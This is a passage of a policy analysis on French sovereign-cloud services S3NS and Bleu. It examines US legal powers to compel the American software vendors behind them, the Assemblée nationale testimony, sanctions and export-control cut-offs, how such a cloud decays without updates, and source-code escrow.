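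Section 702 is poorly suited to obtaining data stored on a disk in Paris, though. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a way to collect information from communications systems in the United States. Agencies select their targets by email address or phone number, which works better for collecting a minister's email than a file of model weights.

Section 702's future is also uncertain. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House failed to extend it. Collection continues because the secret court had approved another year of it in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay valid until they expire. Companies can challenge them before the court, which can punish those that disobey its orders. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.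 Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reported that supporters want to renew the law through the annual defence bill. Congress had not settled this by 18 November. A separate bill would narrow the definition of a provider again.

Without a renewal, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That requirement would protect a French company better than a French ministry, because FISA counts foreign governments as foreign powers.

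### What the vendors told French lawmakers

At the Assemblée nationale hearing in May 2026, the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether the US companies would have to hand over French data if a judge upheld a US demand. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said that Google cooperates with requests from judges, whether German, Canadian, Chilean, American or French. Corine de Bilbao said that Microsoft contests such demands in court and has never given a foreign authority the data of a French public-sector customer. She did not give a yes or no answer on whether Microsoft would be legally required to comply, even when Chatelain repeated the question.

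De Bilbao said that Microsoft can't supply data from a cloud with the SecNumCloud qualification. If Microsoft only supplies Bleu's technology and has no operational control, as she testified, it has a strong defence against an order to hand over Bleu's data, because it would have neither the data nor a right to them. The defence comes from this separation, so it doesn't depend on whether Bleu has qualified yet. But it doesn't cover an order to change the software, which Microsoft controls.

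In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, about French citizens' data that Microsoft hosted. He said under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass the data to foreign authorities without France's agreement. This is Microsoft's best-known admission, and it is good evidence about the company's own cloud, where Microsoft runs the machines and the CLOUD Act therefore plainly applies. Bleu is a different service, so anyone who cites the admission against it would also need to explain how Microsoft would get the data.

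The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête* (2026) compares the testimony with the companies' statistics. Microsoft received 5,587 US requests about its users in the second half of 2025, and 115 of them sought content from outside the United States. Three warrants led it to disclose business customers' content from abroad, including one European company's. Microsoft's report for the first half of 2025 also lists a European company. De Bilbao told the inquiry that there had been one case involving a private company in three years. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's reports unless she meant only French companies or both reports refer to the same company.

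The statistics are even less informative about intelligence orders. US law lets companies publish only broad ranges, so Google reported between 0 and 499 FISA requests for content in the first half of 2025, covering at least 177,500 accounts. No public case involves a partner-run cloud, but Google could not disclose a secret order about S3NS if it had received one.

### Ordering a change to the software

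The closest US precedent involves an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered the phone, but it might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted a version of the operating system without this limit and needed Apple's help because iPhones only run system software that Apple has signed.

In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write and sign that version. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the additional orders they need to carry out their work. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never given courts such a power and that making its engineers write code was forced speech. In March the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on it. A judge in New York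 had already refused a similar request in a drug case, ruling that the Act did not allow it.

In an older case that did reach an appeals court, the FBI had used a car's emergency assistance system to listen to the people inside, with help from the company that ran it. In 2003 the court for the western states ruled that the order for the company's help went too far, because the emergency service couldn't work properly during the eavesdropping and the wiretap law required the FBI to interfere with the service as little as possible. However, the judges accepted that such a company could have a duty to help. A hidden function that copied files while S3NS ran normally would interfere much less.

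Suppose a US court ordered Google to add such a function to S3NS's storage software. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI already had the phone and a warrant to search it. Here the servers would be in France, held by a company that isn't a party to the case. The order wouldn't bind S3NS, which could refuse the update, so Google would have to hide the function from S3NS's inspectors and get the files out past them. Doing so would almost certainly break French law on computer intrusion. No public US ruling appears to have ordered a supplier to deceive a foreign customer in this way.

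The Assemblée nationale quotes the journalist Mourad Krim as writing that US case law has already shown that courts can order companies to modify their systems to allow access, if the ownership structure permits it. He names no case in the quoted passage. The public record supports the weaker claim that judges have sometimes issued such orders and that the limits remain unsettled.

A government could also demand Google's signing key and write the update itself. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small email company whose users included Edward Snowden, to hand over its encryption keys. The owner eventually complied and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty for his earlier refusal without deciding whether the demand for the keys was lawful, because he hadn't raised his main arguments in time. An agency with Google's key could sign an update that appeared to come from Google,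 but it would still have to get the update into the delivery channel to S3NS and past any countersignature check on S3NS's servers.

Intelligence law may let the government compel a vendor less publicly. Section 702 obliges providers to give the government the "assistance necessary" for collection, a phrase that doesn't clearly exclude changing a program. The government told Senator Ron Wyden in 2017 that it had not asked the secret court to force a company to alter its encryption, but outsiders can't check whether it has done so since.

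A company can also cooperate without an order. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to other governments. Google and Microsoft are very different companies, with a lot of foreign business to lose, but a legal analysis of what a court could compel doesn't cover what a company, or one well-placed employee, might agree to do.

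### Britain's order to Apple

British law is more explicit about product changes. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with the approval of an independent judicial commissioner, order a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. The company may not reveal the order without permission.

In January 2025 the British government used this power to demand access to encrypted backups in Apple's cloud, according to The Washington Post, which revealed the order the following month. Apple didn't build the access, but stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain and challenged the order before a tribunal. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October the British press was reporting a new order limited to British users.

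Apple could withdraw one feature from one country and keep selling its phones there. Google could respond similarly to a US order by refusing to supply S3NS with the affected program, which would protect customers' files but leave S3NS without a component it might need. Apple's case became public only because someone leaked the order. If the US Congress passed a law like Britain's, the risk to S3NS would rise immediately, even with no change to its machines or ownership.

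### Is protection from foreign law a yes-or-no matter?

Vincent Strubel of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, told the Assemblée nationale that having a European operator run the foreign technology gives a solid guarantee against foreign demands for data. He objects to sovereignty scores for this reason. The French government takes the same position in *Choix d'un cloud souverain pour les entreprises publiques stratégiques*, its March 2026 answer to a member of parliament. It says that a 2024 law requires this protection when the state and its agencies put their most sensitive data on an outside cloud.

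Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner whose lawsuits overturned two agreements on sending data to the United States, takes a broader view of US law's reach. According to the Assemblée nationale, he told the inquiry that it covers any server in the world to which a US company has access in any way. On his reading, US law would cover S3NS if writing the updates counts as access.

Strubel has the better argument about orders to hand over data. A US court can punish Google for withholding files it could produce, but has little reason to punish it for lacking files that S3NS holds. His yes-or-no test works less well for orders to change software. Google remains fully subject to US law while its code runs inside S3NS, so the protection depends on how well S3NS inspects that code.

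Even the operator's own position is less clear than the test suggests. The US Justice Department said in a 2019 white paper that the CLOUD Act also applies to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States for its courts to have jurisdiction. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 memo for the Dutch cybersecurity centre, as did a University of Cologne legal opinion for the German interior ministry that became public in December 2025. The Cologne opinion added that a cloud company that locks itself out of customers' data could face penalties if US procedure required it to preserve evidence.

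Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business in the United States. A US court could try to reach S3NS or Bleu through them, though it would first have to decide whether a parent company's US business counts against a separate French subsidiary. SecNumCloud's ownership caps limit foreign shareholders but don't cover the foreign business of French ones. No published legal opinion appears to apply the US tests in detail to a licensor in Google's position or an operator in S3NS's.

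A cloud operator can itself face a foreign order for customer data. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for data that the French cloud company OVHcloud kept in France, Britain and Australia. The police didn't need to go through a foreign licensor, because OVHcloud held the data itself. An Ontario court upheld the order in September 2025 because the company did business in Canada, although French officials had warned that complying directly would break French law. OVHcloud asked a higher court to overturn the decision.

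The 1968 French law in that dispute forbids companies to give foreign courts certain business information outside agreed international channels. It gives S3NS a good reason to refuse a US order, but a US judge may not accept that reason. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that the law did not take away American courts' power to order French companies to produce evidence.

### The operator's own government

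A French judge can order S3NS to provide access to data without relying on any of these arguments, because the company has its disks and administrators in France and often holds the keys too. French law also lets authorised intelligence officials require a company that provides encryption to hand over decryption keys within 72 hours, unless the company shows that it can't comply.

The EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, also lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider in another to produce evidence, wherever the data are stored. The provider usually has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A German prosecutor could therefore send an order directly to S3NS. If the order sought the contents of files, the French authorities would usually receive a copy and could object.

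US investigators can also ask France for help under a treaty. For example, if an American AI company believed that a former employee had hidden its stolen weights on S3NS, US prosecutors could ask the French authorities to obtain the files, and a French judge could order S3NS to hand them over. Because S3NS is protected from US law, France decides whether to help. This protection matters a great deal if the two governments are in dispute, but much less if both want the thief caught.

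France has been more cautious about forcing vendors to change their products. In March 2025 the Assemblée nationale rejected a proposal to make encrypted messaging services give investigators access to conversations. But the French authorities have less need for a modified update at S3NS, because S3NS's administrators can already copy a disk. A master key kept outside France would help protect that copy, but it wouldn't protect a running model, because the authorities could order S3NS's staff to capture the model's weights from memory.

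## What happens if updates stop, and what source-code escrow can do

A US order to stop supplying S3NS would be much easier for Google to carry out than the orders for data described in the last section. Google would only have to stop sending updates, without deceiving anyone or getting files past S3NS's inspectors.

Stopping updates is different from switching a cloud off. Microsoft can disable an account in its own cloud within minutes because it runs the servers that check logins, but at S3NS and Bleu the operator runs those servers. Vincent Strubel of ANSSI told the Assemblée nationale that the technology suppliers of a qualified cloud therefore can't interrupt the service, so the "kill switch" scenario doesn't apply. That holds as long as the supplier's code contains no hidden off switch, which the operator can check only by inspecting the code.

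However, Strubel said a long halt in updates would be a major problem for any cloud, because its security would decline quickly. He said the situation would soon become untenable if all of Europe lost updates, and that nobody has a solution to a general cut-off from US or Chinese technology.

The owner of a data centre can also easily switch it off, as Damien Lucas of Scaleway pointed out in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2026), the transcript of a hearing with S3NS's French rivals. He said foreign companies own most of Europe's data centres. Google's representative testified that Thales has its own data centres.

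### Sanctions

Sanctions usually forbid companies from dealing with particular people or organisations. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of US soldiers and the Israeli government. The order bars US companies, including their foreign subsidiaries and employees, from supplying goods or services to the people it targets, according to the Assemblée nationale's final parliamentary inquiry report, *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique* (2026).

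In May 2025 the press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, but had never suspended its services to the court. A year later, Corine de Bilbao of Microsoft France told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft had not cut the court's services. These statements are compatible with the press reports, since Khan could have lost his account while the rest of the court kept theirs. Microsoft's wording leaves open whether the company or the court disconnected him.

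Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who has been under US sanctions since August 2025, testified that Microsoft's position had changed over time as it weighed its legal duties against its business. Google's position was clearer, and its representative, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, confirmed that Guillou couldn't open a Gmail account, even for private use. The court had already announced in October 2025 that it was moving to OpenDesk, a German open-source office suite.

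S3NS is a French company, so the order doesn't directly stop it from serving Guillou, but S3NS might still refuse. Guillou said that two French companies, AXA and MSH International, had stopped reimbursing his medical expenses, although the payments had no connection with the United States. Thales also has US business to protect. A 1996 EU regulation can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions, but the European Commission had not applied it to this case when the inquiry reported. A licensed cloud therefore prevents the licensor from cutting off one customer, but the operator can still do so and may have a reason to.

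In the other well-known case, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner almost half owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, in July 2025. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts a few days later. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that Microsoft had acted unilaterally, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the suspension. Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about continuing service. When the inquiry's chairman asked de Bilbao about "an Indian company", she said it was outside her area and offered to send information.

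Both cases happened in Microsoft's own cloud, where it controlled the accounts. They are good evidence that sanctions can make a US vendor cut off a customer, but they don't show what would happen to updates for a partner-run cloud.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict particular goods, software or technology, so they could stop updates more directly. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to supply China. Synopsys, one of those suppliers, told its staff in China to halt sales and services. The department lifted the restriction about five weeks later.

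A government can also make an exception for updates. When the United States restricted exports to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in 2019, it issued a temporary licence that let Google keep updating existing Huawei phones. That licence expired in August 2020.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, by letter, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

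The French inquiry treats the Anthropic order as proof that the threat of a cut-off is real. The order is strong evidence that Washington will use such orders, and that a company may cut off more customers than an order covers. Anthropic was running the models itself, though. If Google's Gemini model were already installed at S3NS, a similar order could stop Google from sending new versions, but S3NS would still have the existing weights on its disks and could keep running them unless the model needed a key from Google each time it started.

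De Bilbao called the probability of a kill switch extremely low or even nonexistent, because using one would be suicidal for Microsoft's business. Europe accounts for roughly a third of the large US technology companies' revenue, according to the inquiry, so her argument about Microsoft's interests is good, but it is much weaker evidence of what Microsoft would do if Washington ordered it to stop.

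Updates could also stop because of a dispute over money. Philippe Miltin, who runs the French cloud provider Outscale, thinks US suppliers' power to raise prices matters more than a kill switch. If S3NS can't operate for long without updates, Google will be in a strong bargaining position whenever the licence comes up for renewal.

### How a cloud decays without updates

S3NS's customers would notice nothing on the first day after a cut-off, because the installed programs would keep running. A hospital's diagnostic model, for example, would still answer questions.

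Missing security fixes would be the first serious problem. S3NS could adapt and install the fixes that volunteers and companies would continue to publish for open-source components, but it would have to write its own fixes for Google's private code. S3NS would be in most danger when Google repaired a flaw in its own cloud and the details became public, because S3NS would still be running the flawed version.

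Scaleway installs 72 updates a day, or about 26,000 a year. Even if S3NS had to write only 1,000 fixes a year itself, it would need to finish four or five every working day.

Certificates expire on fixed dates. S3NS can renew the ones it issues to its own machines, but a certificate built into the licensor's software is harder to replace. In December 2018, an expired certificate in software from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson cut off mobile data for most of a day for up to 32 million people on the network O2 ran in Britain. S3NS could look for expiry dates in Google's source code, or set the clocks in its quarantine environment forward by a year and see what fails.

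Licence checks could also cause trouble. The ordinary version of Azure Local, a Microsoft product for customers' own data centres, has to connect to Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but customers can't create new ones. Microsoft also sells a fully disconnected version. Bleu would need licences that work without such checks or that it can renew itself.

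Hardware wears out more slowly. If S3NS had 10,000 disks and 1.5% failed each year, it would need 150 replacements a year. An order that applied only to Google wouldn't stop S3NS from buying them, but a general embargo could cut off supplies of disks, processors and accelerators. Manufacturers also discontinue old parts, and a new network card may need a driver that Google's software doesn't include.

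Adding new accelerators would be even harder. NVIDIA could supply its own driver, but Google's software for assigning accelerators to virtual machines would also have to support the new chip. Without Google's help, S3NS might have to keep using the accelerators it already had. A hospital with a small model might not mind for years, but an AI laboratory that needs the newest chips would probably leave.

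Model weights would survive a cut-off better than almost anything else in the cloud. They need no updates, so they can be used for as long as the machines and software around them work. The danger is that an attacker could use flaws in that software to copy the weights.

### How long S3NS and Bleu could carry on

According to Geraud de Lescazes, Thales has publicly committed to keeping S3NS running for twelve months if there is a problem with updates. Philippe Limantour of Microsoft France said that systems don't stop overnight when updates end, and that the risks would become serious after an unspecified number of half-years. He was speaking generally because he didn't have the details of Bleu's system.

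Lucas doubted that any cloud based on US technology could run for a year without its supplier's fixes. He told the inquiry that a company could do so only if it had incredible technology or already knew every flaw that people would discover in the next twelve months.

Scaleway competes with S3NS, and Lucas's joke leaves out what an operator can do without the supplier. S3NS could write some fixes, block network routes to a vulnerable program or turn that program off. It could probably keep its machines running for a year this way. Keeping all the cloud's services available and secure enough for sensitive data is much harder. A customer should ask Thales which of the two it has promised.

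Limantour supported his estimate by pointing out that many traditional data centres already go without updates. But those data centres are a poor standard for a cloud that holds government secrets, where one flaw could expose many customers at once.

Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked Strubel how long a service could run without updates and whether ANSSI considered a lack of updates in its tests. Strubel said security would decline quickly, but he gave no timeframe and didn't answer the question about tests.

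S3NS already has some experience of running its production machines without a direct supply from Google, because Google's updates wait in quarantine first. For a proper disconnection test, S3NS could stop all deliveries to a copy of its cloud for three months, then have its engineers fix several real flaws from the source code without contacting Google. The vendors described no such test at the May hearing, and they didn't say how long Bleu could run without updates. Delos, the German operator, wasn't at that hearing, and how long it could continue would depend on its own staff and contract.

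### How source-code escrow works

In an escrow arrangement, a software supplier deposits its source code with a third party, the escrow agent. If the supplier stops supporting the software, the agent gives the code to the customer, who can then maintain it.

The supplier has to renew the deposit regularly. Thales counts about five million component changes a year at S3NS, so a deposit that Google renewed every three months could be missing up to 1.25 million of them.

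The escrow agent should also check what it receives. The simplest check is whether the files open and nothing is obviously missing. A better one is to compile the code on a clean machine, then run and test the resulting program. Without that test, the customer may not find out until the emergency that the deposited code doesn't compile.

The escrow contract has to list the events that trigger release of the source code. Traditional contracts focus on bankruptcy and broken support agreements, which may not cover a government order. Many also let the supplier object, which sends the dispute to arbitration while the software goes out of date. A cloud operator would do better with a condition the escrow agent can verify alone, such as 30 days without an update.

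Finally, the customer needs permission to use the code, because receiving a copy doesn't automatically give it the right to change the code, run it commercially or hire others to work on it. The supplier can grant these rights in the contract, to take effect when the code is released.

### What source code alone lacks

Even if S3NS received all of Google's source code on the day the updates stopped, it would still need the right versions of the compilers and other tools that Google uses to build its programs.

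S3NS would also need to make its servers accept the result. If the servers check software against a Google key, S3NS must first replace that key on every server. It can't replace NVIDIA's key for firmware.

S3NS would have only its quarantine environment for testing a new version, whereas Google can try it on part of its own very large cloud. S3NS engineers might also need confidential manuals from chip makers to adapt low-level software, and Google may not be allowed to deposit those in escrow.

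Google's engineers would be the hardest thing to replace. About ten years ago, Google's main code repository already held some two billion lines. If the cloud needed a tenth of that, each of the nearly 200 people who work at S3NS, by Thales's count, would have to maintain about a million lines. When Huawei lost access to Google's apps and services, it took years to build replacements, even though Android's core code was public and Huawei had roughly 100,000 people in research and development.

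S3NS's engineers already read Google's code and run the platform every day, though, so in an emergency the code would be far more useful to them than to a company that had never opened it before. Strubel sees this growing command of US technology as a benefit for Europe, although ANSSI didn't set out to create it.

### What the vendors have promised

| Arrangement | Promise | Who would do the work | Main weakness |
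|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's copy in Switzerland | Stored code, with rights for European partners to use it | Partners | They may not be ready to build and run it |
| Google's public cloud | Access to code if the service stops | Customers | Few have enough engineers |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | A replica of the code and twelve months' notice | Amazon's European staff | A US company owns it |
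| S3NS | Source access now and twelve months of upkeep | S3NS | Google still writes the updates |

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the Swiss copy of the code in April 2025. Microsoft promised to fight any order to suspend its European cloud services in court. If it lost, European partners would have the legal right to use the code. Bleu would be an obvious candidate to do so because it already runs Microsoft's technology, but it would need far more machines and staff to serve Microsoft's European customers as well as its own.

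Google's promise covers customers of its public cloud. Geraud de Lescazes said they would get access to the code if Google's service stopped, so those with the necessary engineers could continue by themselves. He admitted it wouldn't be simple. A hospital could do almost nothing with the code for a worldwide cloud platform, though a large technology company might be able to run part of it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the most complete technical arrangement of the three US vendors. Its representative, Julien Lépine, testified that the European staff of its separate sovereign cloud have all the source code and can deploy and maintain it. AWS says it can't end any of this cloud's services without twelve months' notice. Its public affairs director, Arnaud David, cited a Dutch justice ministry study that found events leading to an interruption improbable, though he didn't rule them out.

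Legal protection is weaker because Amazon owns this cloud. The Assemblée nationale argues that US orders would bind Amazon's European subsidiaries and employees, and that a court might refuse to enforce the notice period if it obstructed a presidential order. AWS has the engineers to keep its European cloud running, but US orders may prevent them from doing so. S3NS is less exposed to US orders but has much less experience with the code.

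Geraud de Lescazes also pointed to SecNumCloud's reversibility plan, which deals with losing access to the technology. He said ANSSI has required the plan since 2016. He compared S3NS to France's nuclear power stations, which he said still run on licences from the US company Westinghouse. But unlike S3NS, a reactor doesn't need daily updates from its designer.

In cloud contracts, reversibility usually means that customers can take their data out in a usable form and move elsewhere. This helps customers leave a cloud that is deteriorating without updates, but it doesn't keep that cloud running. Model weights are fairly easy to move. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second, and common model formats work on many clouds. The customer would still have to find free accelerators, perhaps while many others were looking too. A bank that had built hundreds of programs around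 Google's BigQuery data warehouse would need much longer to move, because it would have to rewrite and test many of them.

SecNumCloud also requires the operator to have the in-house skills to keep the service running. The inquiry points out that these skills wouldn't replace the licensor's fixes if the licensor stopped sending them.

### Could a US order block the release?

US export rules can apply to private US software wherever it is stored, including in Switzerland, and sending a copy from Switzerland to France can count as a new export. Published open-source code is mostly exempt, which is one reason it makes a safer foundation.

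An order could therefore forbid Microsoft to release the Swiss copy. Its effect would depend on who can open the store. If a Microsoft employee has to approve the release, the US government can block it by ordering Microsoft not to approve it. If an independent Swiss agent holds a complete copy and can open it alone, the government would have to pressure the agent, which might resist or might fear US penalties. Microsoft didn't specify in its April 2025 announcement who can open the store.

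S3NS is in a better position if the source code it can read is a complete copy on its own machines in France, because nobody would need to release it. The US government could still forbid Google to help and threaten Thales with penalties for using the code. Thales would then have to choose between its French customers and its US business. An existing right to use the code would help Thales defend a decision to keep using it, but wouldn't remove the threat of penalties.

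### A second copy to protect

Source-code escrow helps a service keep running if updates stop, but it doesn't prevent the licensor from reaching hosted data. While updates continue, Google's programs handle customers' files the same way whether or not a copy of the code is in escrow. A deposit also doesn't prove that the programs on the servers were built from the deposited code. Proving that would require a reproducible build.

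After a cut-off, once S3NS stopped accepting Google's updates and built its own, nobody at Google could send it a new malicious version. Customers would face less risk from Google but more from outsiders exploiting old flaws.

Source code held in escrow is worth stealing because a thief could search it for flaws that affect every cloud using it. In October 2025 the US security company F5 disclosed that government-backed hackers had taken some of its source code, along with details of flaws it hadn't yet fixed. The US cybersecurity agency ordered federal bodies to install F5's updates urgently. After the SolarWinds attackers viewed Microsoft's source code in 2020, the company said its products' security didn't depend on keeping the code secret. Designing software this way is sensible, but stolen code still saves an attacker a lot of work.

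An escrow agent can keep its copy encrypted on machines with no network connection and require two people to open it. S3NS can't store its working copy this way, because its engineers need the code to inspect updates. Keeping another copy offline at S3NS would add little to the risk the working copy already poses, and it would be useful if the working copy were damaged.

Unlike source code, model weights can be used without rebuilding anything. If Google put Gemini's weights in escrow, S3NS could use them after a cut-off. Anyone who stole them could use them too, so the deposit would need much stronger protection than source code, and Google would have good reason to refuse to make it.

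### The inquiry's findings

The inquiry committee examined its report behind closed doors on 8 July 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 47*, 2026). The report concludes that none of the large US vendors' technical or contractual measures seems to remove the risk of a cut-off entirely. It finds that SecNumCloud doesn't protect a cloud from losing its updates, and that this is a particular problem for clouds like S3NS. Chatelain questions whether operators that rely on US technology could guarantee the best security for even six months.

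Google's main answer at the May hearing had been Thales's twelve-month commitment, and Microsoft's had been Limantour's estimate in half-years. Neither company gave test results, so Chatelain's doubt is reasonable, but she also had no test showing that S3NS would fail within six months.

The report recommends that a committee of economists estimate how much a general US cut-off would cost France and Europe, including the loss of GDP in each sector. The estimate could help the government decide how much to spend on alternatives, but S3NS's customers still wouldn't know how long their cloud would last.

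The finding about SecNumCloud matches Strubel's testimony. He would object to singling out S3NS, because every qualified cloud uses some foreign technology and would suffer if updates stopped. But the clouds would not all suffer equally. Scaleway, which isn't one of the qualified clouds he was describing, says it writes its own software, uses open-source components and depends on no outside company's licence. In a cut-off, it would lose some foreign updates, but its engineers could keep maintaining the core platform code they wrote, while S3NS's engineers would have to take over code that Google wrote.
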